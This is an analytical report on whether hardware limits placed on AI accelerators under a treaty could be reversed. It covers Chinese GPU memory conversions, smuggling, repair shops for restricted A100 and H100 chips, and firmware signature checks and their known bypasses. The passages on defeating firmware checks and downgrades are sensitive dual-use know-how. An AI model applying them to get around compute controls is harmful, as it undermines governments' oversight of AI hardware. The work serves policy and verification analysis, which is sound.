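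A conversion line depends above all on a supply of donor cards. The stock that entered China before the 2023 ban would eventually run out, and American rules allowed NVIDIA to sell only "D" versions of the RTX 5090 there. CT nevertheless had stacks of the standard model from Zotac, Palit and Inno3D, still in their retail packaging. Wccftech says the cards were smuggled. GamersNexus met middlemen in Asia who connect suppliers of restricted GPUs with buyers, and reports that in August 2025 American authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in California for allegedly smuggling tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs.

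Some claims about where the cards come from are little more than rumor. PC Gamer covered a video that supposedly showed RTX 5090s being tested before their launch, at a plant in Batam, Indonesia. The plant reportedly made Zotac cards and was said to exist to keep supplying China despite the American restrictions. The writer had doubts, and the article later carried a statement threatening action over "unfounded speculation".

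By September 2026, photographs of hundreds of RTX 5090s on pallets were circulating online. *В Сеть попали фотографии сотен GeForce RTX 5090 на палетах* (MPAK, 2026) presents them as purchases by companies that build AI servers and adds that the number of cards sold this way can only be guessed. The photographs don't show whether the cards were meant for conversion, since a server builder with enough space can install them as they are. The October footage tells us more about where converters get their cards. It shows a mixture of brands, including the Founders Edition, which suggests that someone had collected the cards from many sellers rather than diverted one manufacturer's shipment.

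The supply of donor cards may be shrinking. NVIDIA has reportedly stopped making the RTX 5090, and by late October the cheapest custom models in the United States cost $8,500, according to Fox and Lion. A factory that can't get donor cards has to close or convert another model, however good its equipment is. A state that wanted to restore its own downgraded chips would not have this problem, because it would already own them.

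### Fake cards, listings and tested products

Factories that keep only the GPU and memory leave behind large numbers of boards and coolers. In 2023 some of these sold in China for $50 or less, according to Tom's Hardware. A reassembled board and cooler look like a complete graphics card from the outside.

Northwest Repair, the business that examined the dead 48 GB card, received a Zotac RTX 5090 from a customer who had paid $2,000 for it. The board had no GPU or memory. 3DTested's *Scam RTX 5090 bought for $2,000 missing entire GPU chip* reports that a genuine card regularly cost almost $3,000 at the time. The thieves had probably found a way to sell the card twice, once as chips and once as an empty shell. They needed someone who could desolder a large GPU and all the memory around it, and a buyer for the parts, neither of which is hard to find if factories and repair shops do the same work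 every day.

*Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) describes another fraud, a card with a piece of plastic in place of the GPU silicon. Its markings gave a production date in 2030, and its memory did not work. The low price should have warned the buyer, but the card shows that even a photograph of a bare GPU is weak evidence that the chip is real.

News reports can be unreliable too. In late 2023, Wccftech put the price of an RTX 4090 in China at close to $10,000, while Tom's Hardware put it at over $2,700. The higher figure may have come from a few extreme asking prices.

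These cases are a reason for caution about reports that the trade has spread to other card models. Some of those reports are based on cards that people have taken apart and run, and others only on an advertisement.

| Card | Original memory | Converted version | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 48 GB | Reviewers and repairers have tested finished cards and taken them apart |
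| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 32 GB with blower | Videos of production lines and of tests by the factories |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | Blower card | Photograph from a second-hand marketplace |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 32 GB | Reports of cards on sale in China |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 96 GB | Listing on Alibaba |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 128 GB | Advertisement |

3DTested's *Desperate Chinese factories repurpose last-gen RTX 3090 GPUs into AI accelerators* describes factories converting the older RTX 3090 soon after the first RTX 4090 conversion lines appeared. The report is plausible because the work is the same and the card already has 24 GB of memory.

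The 32 GB version of the RTX 5080 is also plausible. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA’s RTX 5080 Is Now Being Sold in a “Chunky” 32GB VRAM* that Chinese sellers are offering it for AI work. The standard card has eight memory channels with one 2 GB chip on each, so a clamshell board would double its capacity, as it does the RTX 4090's. The older RTX 4080 also has eight channels and could reach 32 GB too. Either card would still need firmware that accepts the new layout, and only a test of a finished card can show that it works.

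The larger RTX 5090s are more doubtful. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted* describes a version advertised at $13,200. It would need 32 memory chips of 4 GB each, but the largest that manufacturers were selling for graphics cards at the time held 3 GB. The seller may have had early samples, or the card may never have existed in that form.

The 96 GB version is technically possible, but its price is hard to explain. The factory couldn't reuse the donor card's 2 GB chips, so it would have to buy all 96 GB. This would cost $1,152 at the $12 per GB in the earlier RTX 4090 estimate, or $2,400 at the Japanese shop's $25. At the higher memory price, the $3,888 asked on Alibaba would leave less than $1,500 for the GPU, the board, the cooler and any profit. A factory with cheap, damaged donor cards might manage that, but the price could equally be bait.

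## Repair of restricted A100 and H100 accelerators

A treaty would mainly concern data-center accelerators like the A100 and H100, which have their memory inside the package. Chinese firms do not appear to upgrade these the way they upgrade gaming cards. They do repair broken ones, which also involves working on the board around an intact package.

### The Reuters investigation

Most public information about this trade comes from a July 2025 Reuters investigation, which BNN Bloomberg published in full as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters anonymously that around a dozen firms offered such repairs, and that they themselves mostly fixed H100s, along with A100s and other chips.

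The first firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company for AI chip repairs, and a co-owner said it was repairing up to 500 chips a month. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, depending on the fault. At 500 repairs, it would take in 5 to 10 million yuan (about $0.7 to $1.4 million) a month.

The second firm rented out GPUs until it switched to repairs in 2025. It said it could repair up to 200 AI chips a month. It charged about 10 percent of a GPU's original selling price, which would be roughly $3,100 for a $31,000 H100.

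All of these figures are the firms' own claims, and both monthly totals are upper limits. The first firm also advertised on social media that it had a test room with space for 256 servers, where it could simulate a customer's data center. That is far more space than 500 repairs a month would need. If each GPU were tested for a week, about 120 would be in the room at any time, enough to fill 15 eight-GPU servers. The firm may use the remaining space to test customers' complete servers, or it may have built for future growth, but the size of the room does not confirm the number of repairs.

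Owners use these firms because NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China. In other countries, NVIDIA usually replaces a defective GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years. Chinese law does not prohibit buying, selling or repairing the chips, though the firms were wary of attention from the US and Chinese governments.

Many of the chips had been running around the clock for years. Industry sources told Reuters that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which means roughly 2 to 4 percent of GPUs need repair each month. Data from outside China suggest this is realistic. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM as reporting failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI systems, with many of the failures requiring vendor repair. The comparison is rough because IBM's figure is for hardware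 in general.

Repair was also much cheaper than replacement. A server with eight H20s, the weaker chips that NVIDIA could legally sell in China, was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan, or 125,000 yuan per GPU. Even the most expensive repair at the first firm cost about a sixth of that per-GPU price, and the repaired chip was better suited to training. The incentive to repair has probably grown since. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000.

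### The claim of tens of thousands of repairs a year

TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* combines the first firm's 500 repairs a month with the estimate of 12 firms and suggests that they could repair tens of thousands of chips a year. If all 12 firms worked at that rate, they would repair 72,000 a year. But only one firm reported that rate, and the total depends heavily on how many chips the ten firms that gave no figures were repairing.

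| Assumption about the other ten firms | Repairs a month, all firms | Repairs a year |
|---|---|---|
| They repair almost nothing | 700 | 8,400 |
| Each repairs 50 chips a month | 1,200 | 14,400 |
| Each matches the second firm, at 200 a month | 2,700 | 32,400 |
| All 12 firms match the first, at 500 a month | 6,000 | 72,000 |

For the total to reach 20,000 a year, the other ten would have to average about 97 repairs a month each. That is possible, but a total of 72,000 a year is unlikely. The first firm had 15 years of experience with GPUs and enough business to justify a separate company, so it was probably one of the largest.

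The number of chips in China does not show which repair figure is right. If each GPU needs repair once every two to five years, 8,400 repairs a year would imply 17,000 to 42,000 GPUs, and 72,000 repairs would imply 144,000 to 360,000. China may well have had enough GPUs for the higher figure, because the A100 was on sale for more than two years before the United States restricted it and smugglers have brought in more chips since.

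The firms count repairs of any kind, and some of these may have needed no soldering. Even an accurate total would therefore not show how many GPU packages they had removed and resoldered.

### Which faults the shops can repair

Reuters lists the shops' services as testing software, repairing fans, diagnosing and repairing faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacing broken parts. In *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*, Shilov uses this list and general knowledge of the hardware to work out which faults the shops can fix. Much of the result is inference, which Shilov marks with words like "probably". The table sorts the faults by location and adds evidence from other repairs.

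| Location | Typical fault | Repairable? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Dried-out thermal paste, failed fans | Yes | Fan repair is among the services in the Reuters report |
| Connectors | Bent or oxidized pins | Yes | A technician filmed a repair on an H200 |
| Power circuitry on the board | Failed transistors or capacitors | Probably | Inference, and one firm's advertisement |
| Solder joints under the package | Cracks from repeated heating and cooling | Probably | Inference, and similar work on gaming cards |
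| HBM | Bad memory cells or a dead stack | Some bad cells can be bypassed; replacing a stack is unproven | Study of working GPUs, and one firm's advertisement |
| Die and interposer | Cracked die, interposer layers coming apart | No | Shilov's judgment |

Shilov takes the mention of fans as a sign that the shops service plug-in cards as well as server modules. The inference is weak because the plug-in versions of the A100 and H100 have no fans and rely on the server's airflow. The fans may belong to servers or to other cards that the shops repair.

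The best-documented board repair on this type of hardware is of an H200 plug-in card, which has the same die design as the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Troublesome 16-pin connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU* describes the repair by Northwest Repair, which also examined the dead 48 GB RTX 4090. Someone had apparently forced the power cable in and bent most of the connector's pins. The technician used pins from a spare connector to rebuild the four small sense pins, which signal how much power the cable can supply.

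The technician first soldered the new pins in the wrong order, then rearranged the wires on the plug to match. The card still would not start because of a short circuit on the board, so the technician disconnected the sense pins from the card, which restored power. The technician returned the card without fully testing it, and the owner later confirmed that it worked. Repairing the connector was enough to save the card, worth about $30,000, because its expensive parts were undamaged.

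Removing and reattaching the package is the most important step in reversing a board-level downgrade, but there is less evidence for it. GamersNexus met shops that salvage silicon from the boards of banned GPUs, but these may have been RTX 4090s, which are also banned and are the cards it filmed being converted. There appears to be no public film or test report of a shop moving an H100 package to another board.

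Rework shops can probably repair A100s and H100s, because the package attaches to its board with solder balls, as the RTX 4090's does. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes the version in one of NVIDIA's combined processors as a single ball-grid part measuring 58.4 by 55.2 millimeters, with six HBM stacks inside, so a technician can remove it without handling the stacks individually. But uneven heating can bend a package this large, and the heat could also damage the stacks. Mistakes are also far more expensive than on a gaming card.

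### Why repairs stop at the package

The solder balls under the H100 package are roughly a millimeter apart and large enough for a repair shop to clean off and replace. Inside the package, much smaller joints connect the die and the HBM stacks to the interposer, which is usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

Each HBM stack on an H100 has 1,024 data lines, compared with 32 for each GDDR chip on a standard RTX 4090. Those lines and the connections for power and control share an area of about a square centimeter, with joints less than a tenth of a millimeter apart. Manufacturers normally fill the gaps between the joints with a resin that hardens and does not melt when the solder is reheated. To replace a stack, a technician would have to free it from the resin, clean the contacts under it and align a new stack without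 damaging the die or the other stacks a few millimeters away.

The interposer is easy to break. Tom's Hardware's *Is AMD Vega's Package Construction A Problem?* examined an older gaming card with HBM and found its interposer "extremely thin and fragile". AMD warned its partners to be careful even when cleaning off thermal paste. Chip-packaging plants have machines that can place parts precisely enough for this work, but they assemble new packages from tested parts and have little reason to take finished ones apart.

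This limit matters because many faults occur inside the package. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) lists the causes of unexpected interruptions in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. HBM caused the most, 155, or 22.9 percent of the total. Faulty GPU computation caused another 7.4 percent, and the small, fast memory within the GPU caused 1.2 percent. These three causes account for almost a third of all interruptions and about 40 percent of those that came from hardware.

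However, an interruption does not always mean permanent damage. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting failed training jobs, cites data from 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which 22.7 percent of failures cleared when training restarted on the same hardware. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the share was 73 percent.

In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analyzed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. They found memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, measured by the average time between errors. This need not contradict the finding about HBM, because their hardware category includes many control faults that a reboot can clear. In one case, a fault in the processor that manages the GPU took its server out of service for 23 hours, until a reboot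 fixed it.

Newer GPUs also have more memory that can fail. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s with 96 GB had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40 GB. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which would explain most of the difference.

According to Cui and colleagues, the A100 and H100 can work around some memory faults by replacing a faulty row of memory cells with a spare. Once that part of the memory runs out of spares, the replacement fails, and Delta's engineers swap out GPUs that repeatedly report such failures. A Chinese firm that offers to diagnose and repair memory faults may therefore be resetting GPUs and checking their spare rows without opening a package.

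### Claims of HBM replacement

At least one firm says it can replace individual HBM stacks on H100s and H200s. Ensei, a company registered in Hong Kong with repair operations in Japan, advertises the service in *Datacenter GPU Repair*. It charges $2,000 to $8,000 for repairs, with memory work at the higher end, and offers a 90-day warranty. The firm inspects damage with X-rays and says it can get parts through suppliers in China. Diagnosis takes one to three working days, and repair takes three to seven.

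If Ensei can repair HBM reliably, the package is less of a barrier than it seems, and a state might restore H100s whose memory had been partly disabled under a treaty. But the advertisement gives no success rate and no example of a finished HBM repair. It also calls the job "BGA rework", which usually means resoldering a package to its board, a much easier task. The firm turns away units with cracked substrates.

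There is better evidence that HBM can survive removal from a package designed for its removal. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a way around American export rules, which restricted separate HBM stacks but allowed stacks packaged with low-performance chips. Samsung's distributor sent HBM to Faraday, a chip design company, which had it packaged with a cheap logic die and shipped to China. Chinese companies could then desolder the memory. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) adds that Huawei installed the recovered stacks in its own Ascend 910C accelerators.

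Patel and colleagues think the packages had weak, low-temperature solder so that the memory would come off easily. NVIDIA had no such reason to make the H100's memory removable. The recovered stacks also went into new packages, which is ordinary work for a packaging plant, whereas a repairer would have to fit a stack into a used package.

No public report appears to document anyone replacing a memory stack on a used A100 or H100 and testing the result. Some shop may have done it privately, since the firms avoid attention and a working method would be valuable. So far, there is much stronger evidence for repairs around the package than for repairs inside it.

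### H200s, Blackwell servers and complete racks

The H200 is the newest NVIDIA accelerator with a public record of independent repair. Its legal status in China differs from the H100's. The Tom's Hardware article *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported the first licensed deliveries in August 2026, before NVIDIA stopped shipments. NVIDIA may be able to support the licensed chips, which would leave the repair shops mainly with smuggled ones.

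There is no public evidence of repair for Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, though demand for it should be strong. The price of a server with eight B300s, a late Blackwell model, doubled within six months to more than 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million (Mujtaba, 2026, *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips*). By November, such servers were on sale in China for as much as $3.4 million (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). At these prices, an owner would have good reason to try almost any repair before scrapping a GPU.

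Ensei nevertheless declines B200s, an earlier Blackwell model, saying they are still under NVIDIA's warranty, but the warranty does not help owners of smuggled B200s. Reports may be lacking because most of the chips have not yet run for the two to five years after which GPUs generally need repair.

When Blackwell GPUs fail, more of the hardware will be impossible for a board repairer to fix. Each GPU has two large dies and eight HBM stacks in one package, according to Epoch AI. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* found that each stack in a B300 server consists of 12 memory dies on top of a base die. If any of these parts fails completely, the owner may have to replace the whole package.

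Complete racks are harder still to maintain, since dozens of GPUs share power, cooling and fast links. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far fetched reports of smuggling*, smugglers reportedly preferred servers with eight B200s to racks with 72 GPUs because the servers were smaller and easier to hide. NVIDIA said it had seen no evidence of the smuggling operation described in that report. But *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes restricted hardware installed in China that included a complete GB300 rack, which Bloomberg traced to the manufacturer Gigabyte. No report seems to cover who repairs such racks in China, or whether anyone there can.

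NVIDIA has consistently said that chips without its support are a bad investment. It told Reuters in 2025 that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". At NVIDIA's June 2026 shareholder meeting, chief executive Jensen Huang called data centers built from smuggled products a dead end (The Next Web, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*, 2026). A month later, the company said diverted products would get "no service, support, or updates" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*).

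NVIDIA has an interest in discouraging smuggling and reassuring the American government. The repair trade is hard to reconcile with its broadest claim, that unsupported chips are useless, since owners would not keep paying for H100 repairs if that were true. Huang's argument is stronger for large systems, where one faulty link or GPU can stop a job running on thousands of GPUs. Even there, Huang may be too pessimistic. According to the same Tom's Hardware article, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Blackwell GPUs that may have been smuggled. If they were, the lack of official support did not prevent a major training run.

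### Repairing a fault and replacing a missing board

A broken H100 usually comes to the shop with most of its original parts. The technician can compare its measurements with those of a working unit of the same model and, if a power component has failed, replace only that component. If the board is beyond repair, the shop could in principle move the GPU package to a good board from another H100 whose own package has failed.

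If a treaty required the parties to destroy every original board, a state with intact GPU packages would have no suitable boards to solder them to. The RTX 4090 converters bought new boards from outside suppliers, but neither Reuters nor Shilov mentions anyone making new boards for the H100. An H100 server module needs more power than an RTX 4090 and also needs wiring for NVLink, so its board would be harder to copy. A shop that can replace a few pins on an H200's power connector can't necessarily build the whole board.

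Deliberate downgrades would in some ways be easier to reverse, because most of the packages would have been working shortly before. Once engineers had a suitable board, technicians could also repeat the same steps on every unit, as they do when converting gaming cards.

The repair firms' results are little help in estimating how many packages would survive those steps. Reuters reports how many chips the two firms claimed to repair, but not how many they received or gave up on. Ensei charges a $350 diagnostic fee when it cannot fix a unit, but does not say how often that happens.

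## Limits held in firmware and inside the chip

Even with a new board and good solder joints, a GPU may not be able to use the new parts. The firmware may not support the new arrangement, or the die may contain settings that work on the board cannot change. A treaty could use either kind of limit to reinforce a board-level downgrade, so it matters how well such limits have held against people who wanted to remove them.

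### Two older cards with room for more memory

The RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018, has 11 GB of memory. Its 352 data lines form eleven channels, each connected to one 1 GB chip. The card's memory type, GDDR6, also comes in 2 GB chips that fit the same positions, so a technician can double the capacity by replacing all eleven chips on the original board.

The RTX 2080 Ti's die design supports more memory than the card shipped with. KOCPC's *The AI wave and memory shortage have spawned a graphics card modding* (2026) gives the limit as 24 GB, while TechPowerUp gives 48 GB, the capacity of the Quadro RTX 8000, a professional card with the same die design. Both figures are consistent with the full design's twelve memory channels, which provide 24 GB with one 2 GB chip per channel and 48 GB with two. The converted RTX 2080 Ti stops at 22 GB because this model uses only eleven channels, and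 replacing the memory chips does not enable the twelfth.

After the swap, the card's settings no longer match its memory, so the technician has to change the small resistors on the board that indicate which type of memory chip it carries. Accounts differ on whether this is enough. Notebookcheck's *The RTX 2080 Ti refuses to die* mentions only the chips and the resistors. According to KOCPC, the firmware must also change to recognize the new capacity and adjust the memory's timing. Nasir (2026), in *GPU repair service will upgrade the 11GB of VRAM*, likewise says that the resistor change supports a new BIOS (the card's firmware).

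An early attempt by VIK-on, the technician who later converted an RTX 4090 on video, may explain the disagreement. VIK-on repaired a badly damaged RTX 2080 Ti, installed 22 GB and changed the resistor settings. TechPowerUp reports that the card started but was unstable, and the screen flickered. So changing the resistors can be enough to start the card but not to make it reliable. Larger memory chips generally need longer pauses to refresh their contents, and timings written for 1 GB chips may be too short for them.

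Today's converted cards work well but are slightly slower. KOCPC gives their bandwidth as 598 GB per second, down from 616. That is 13.6 gigabits per second on each data line instead of 14, so the new firmware probably lowers the memory speed a little. The score in a common graphics test fell by 2.4 percent, which hardly matters to a buyer who wants to run a larger model.

The work has become routine. In August 2026 a Hong Kong seller was offering finished 22 GB cards on eBay for about $500, and the listing included a photograph of a large box of them. Buyers could not choose the brand. On Xianyu (Goofish), a Chinese second-hand marketplace, the conversion alone cost about 960 yuan ($130), less than half what the Japanese shop charged. High memory prices have hurt some competitors, and the British company GPU Solutions has suspended its RTX 2080 Ti upgrades.

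The RTX 3080, which came out two years later, has ten channels with one 1 GB chip on each. Club386's *Chinese brand Fengpo launches RTX 3080 20GB card* describes how Fengpo doubled the memory to 20 GB. Some RTX 3080 boards have ten empty memory positions on the back, so Fengpo only had to solder ten more 1 GB chips there. This creates a clamshell layout like the 48 GB RTX 4090's, but without a new board. KOCPC advises buyers to look for a particular version of the GPU, because board layouts and memory arrangements differ and not every RTX 3080 is suitable.

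Fengpo's card cost about $447 in China, roughly the price of a 10 GB version in the United States. A Bilibili reviewer took it apart and found it professionally made. It performed like any other RTX 3080 in games and could run AI models too large for the 10 GB version.

Club386 does not mention firmware, but Fengpo must have used a version that supports two chips on each channel, since the ordinary version is written for one. Its source is unclear. NVIDIA and its partners had developed a 20 GB version of a related card, the RTX 3080 Ti, before releasing the card with 12 GB. According to Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3080 Ti*, the firmware of the unreleased version leaked. Firmware for 20 GB on this die design therefore existed outside NVIDIA, although it was written for a different model.

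| | RTX 2080 Ti | RTX 3080 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory before and after | 11 GB, 22 GB | 10 GB, 20 GB | 24 GB, 48 GB |
| Channels in use | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Change to the memory | Larger chips in the same positions | Ten more chips on the back | Twelve more chips on the back |
| Board | Original | Original, if it has empty positions | New |
| Change to the firmware | New capacity and timings | Support for two chips per channel | Support for two chips per channel |

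### How a GPU checks its firmware

Owners of older graphics cards could edit the firmware freely. NVIDIA ended this with the GeForce 900 series in 2014. According to TechPowerUp (2023), the company added a security processor to the die that prevents the GPU from starting with unauthorized firmware.

The check relies on a digital signature. NVIDIA computes a hash, a short summary of the firmware, and signs it with a secret key. The GPU uses a matching public key to confirm that the signature belongs to that exact firmware. If someone changes even one setting in a copy of the firmware, the signature no longer matches. They can't make a new one without NVIDIA's secret key, because the public key can only check signatures.

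The first program the GPU runs must also be protected, because an attacker who could replace the checking program could make it approve anything. NVIDIA puts this first program in read-only memory inside the die, where nobody can rewrite it. Each program then checks the next one before letting it run. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes how, in the A100's generation and earlier ones, the hardware verifies a small program with access to almost everything on the chip, which then verifies and starts others with fewer privileges.

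The H100 and Blackwell generations have a simpler arrangement, with one dedicated security processor in charge. It starts as soon as the GPU powers on and finishes its checks before the computer's driver loads, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

All of these circuits are inside the package. A shop that moves an H100 package to another board moves the checks with it, so soldering alone does not get around them.

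Tom's Hardware explains that, besides needing a valid signature, the firmware compares its own device ID, which identifies the GPU model, with the one in the chip. A converter therefore can't simply copy the firmware of an RTX 6000 Ada. That card has the right amount of memory and its firmware has a genuine NVIDIA signature, but the firmware was made for a GPU with a different ID.

Some settings can be changed without new firmware. The kernel documentation for the H100's generation describes an interface for reading and changing several of them, including memory error correction and the NVLink configuration. The card stores the chosen values and applies them each time it starts. In principle, such a setting could be used under a treaty to restrict the links of H100s already in data centers without soldering, but only until the owner found a way to change it back. The documentation does not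 explain how far the NVLink setting can limit the links or what permission is needed to change it.

NVIDIA's firmware checks have failed before. In August 2023, TechPowerUp reported on two new, independently developed tools that bypassed the signature check on cards up to the RTX 20 series, so owners could load firmware they had edited. Until then, the check had gone about nine years without a publicly known bypass. The RTX 2080 Ti belongs to the newest generation on which the tools allowed edited firmware, which probably helps explain why so many shops convert it. On the RTX 4090, the tools could only load official firmware from another brand's version of the card.

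### The RTX 4090 without a leak

The 48 GB RTX 4090 is harder to explain because Tom's Hardware describes its firmware as leaked and modified, yet the 2023 tools could not make an RTX 4090 accept edited firmware. The leaked file may have been an internal NVIDIA version with a valid signature, "modified" only in the sense that it differed from the public one. Alternatively, someone may have had an unpublished way around the signature check, or the signature may not have covered the whole file. The first explanation is the simplest, because NVIDIA had good reason to test larger memory on this die. If it is correct, the converters never defeated the signature check, because NVIDIA itself had signed the firmware they used.

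If nothing had leaked, a shop could still have bought a double-sided board and soldered on 24 memory chips, but the finished card would probably not have started, or would have used only part of its memory. The shop's easiest option would have been to leave the RTX 4090's memory alone, sell blower cards, as many factories did, and upgrade memory only on older models like the RTX 2080 Ti.

A more ambitious shop might base its card on one of NVIDIA's professional cards. In November 2026, a computer for sale on Goofish contained what appeared to be an RTX 5090 with 96 GB of memory. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) reports that it had the RTX 5090's GPU and sixteen 3 GB memory chips. These account for only 48 GB, so the rest were presumably on the other side of the board. VIK-on believes the card is based on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q, a 96 GB workstation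 card that costs at least €16,500.

This makes the 96 GB cards advertised in China somewhat more believable. NVIDIA had already designed a board for this amount of memory, and someone converting a card could copy it or obtain one. But the professional card's firmware should not accept an RTX 5090's GPU, and HardverFokusz.hu does not explain how the seller solved this problem or report a test showing that all 96 GB worked.

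Otherwise, the shop would have to wait for someone to find a flaw. Hobbyists found two in the fall of 2026. The first lets owners of RTX 30, 40 and 50 cards run altered firmware settings even though NVIDIA signs its firmware, according to TechSpot's *This mod lets Nvidia GeForce owners run a custom VBIOS* (2026). The developer raised the power limit from 600 to 700 watts on what appears to be an RTX 5090, and from 550 to 671 watts on an RTX 4090. The tools adjust power, voltage and fans but not memory capacity, so they would not have produced a 48 GB card.

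They do show that a treaty's limit on power might achieve little if it existed only in firmware. A board with too few power components would be a stronger limit, because no setting can make the board deliver more current than its components allow. The developer expects NVIDIA to close the gap in a future driver, but an owner could keep using the old one.

The other flaw concerns a limit on computing speed. NVIDIA's gaming cards perform one type of AI calculation at half speed, while professional cards from the RTX 20 and 30 generations do not have this limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reports that modders have removed the limit from all three generations of gaming cards. The RTX 4090's peak speed in these calculations doubled, and an RTX 3090 Ti gained up to 80 percent in matrix arithmetic, the main work of an AI model. Real programs gained much less,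 and chatbots generated text at about the same speed as before because memory bandwidth limits text generation.

The half-speed limit, introduced on the RTX 20 series in 2018, lasted about eight years. A flaw then made it possible to remove the limit on three generations at once, without new parts. Once someone has found such a flaw, owners can use it on thousands of cards with little extra work, whereas undoing a board-level downgrade takes a technician's time on every card.

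A government could pay specialists to search for flaws instead of waiting for hobbyists to find them. It could also recruit someone inside NVIDIA or try to steal the signing key, which would let it sign any firmware. The United States might have an easier way, since it could pressure NVIDIA, an American company, to sign full-speed firmware. China has no comparable power over NVIDIA. A downgrade that depended only on NVIDIA's signature would therefore restrain China more than the United States, and Chinese negotiators would be right to object to it.

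### NVIDIA's reduced chips for China

Since 2022 NVIDIA has weakened some of its chips to sell them in China. The buyers knew exactly what the full versions could do, and many had money and good engineers. These chips are the nearest commercial equivalent to accelerators downgraded under a treaty, although NVIDIA weakened them before sale.

| Reduced chip | Full version | What NVIDIA reduced | Full | Reduced |
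|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | Working core blocks | 128 | 114 |
| A800 | A100 | NVLink speed | 600 GB per second | 400 GB per second |
| H800 | H100 server module | NVLink speed | 900 GB per second | 400 GB per second |

The RTX 4090D uses the same die design as the RTX 4090 but with 14 more core blocks disabled, which NVIDIA normally does with fuses. Chinese shops were soon selling the card with 48 GB of memory, so they could get past the limits set by its board and firmware. In *Chinese AI & Cloud Providers Bump Up Memory*, Zuhair relied on a Chinese AI expert's account of these cards and had no pictures of them. The article gives their memory and price but not their core counts.

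The converted cards probably kept the RTX 4090D's lower number of working blocks. Sellers continued to call them RTX 4090Ds, and a shop that had restored the missing blocks would have had good reason to advertise it. Ordinary software can read the number of working blocks on a converted card, so this would be easy to check.

Even so, the RTX 4090D is a weak test of whether fuses can stop rework shops, because the shops have more reason to double its memory than to restore its 14 disabled blocks. Restoring all 14 would add only about 12 percent to the card's computing power, which is worth much less to buyers than twice the memory. Some of the blocks may also be flawed.

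The A800 is a better test because NVIDIA reduced its link speed, which large AI developers care about. The American rules of October 2022 applied to chips that combined high computing power with links of at least 600 GB per second. NVIDIA kept the A100's computing power and lowered the link speed to 400 GB per second, according to a Chinese distributor's specifications cited in eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The A100 has twelve NVLink connections of 50 GB per second each, so NVIDIA could have produced the A800 by disabling four of them or by slowing all twelve.

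NVIDIA said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US export limit, and told AI Business that the hardware ensures this (*Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*). If so, new firmware alone would not restore the links' original speed.

But "hardware" could mean the die, another part of the package or the board, and the difference matters for a treaty. A shop could remove a limit on the board by moving the package to an A100 board, but a limit in the die would move with the package. NVIDIA had promised the American government that the limit would hold, so it probably put the limit in the die.

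NVIDIA did the same with the H100. The cut-down version, the H800, has links that run at less than half the H100's speed. TechPowerUp news editor T0@st describes the H800 as a legal alternative offered by NVIDIA and reports that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, continued to buy it.

The value of restoring these links depends on how much time the GPUs spend waiting for them. If a training run on A100s spends 10 percent of its time on NVLink transfers, the same run on A800s would take 5 percent longer, because the transfers would take 1.5 times as long. The H800's links are slower than the H100's by a factor of 2.25, so with the same 10 percent share, a run would take 12.5 percent longer. If transfers took up 30 percent of the time, the run would take 15 percent longer on A800s and 37.5 percent longer on H800s.

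Developers can reduce these losses by having the GPUs calculate and transfer data at the same time. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. For a company with engineers that good, improving the software was safer than tampering with expensive accelerators, because a software improvement works on every chip and can't break any. Companies therefore had a reason to undo the limits, but a weaker one than the difference in link speed suggests.

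If no one had publicly reported a restored A800 or H800, that would still be weak evidence that the limits held. Shops sell converted RTX 4090s to strangers, who take them apart on camera, but a data center that restored its own A800s would have nothing to sell. It would also have good reason to keep quiet, because publicity would help NVIDIA strengthen its next chip and might lead to tighter export rules.

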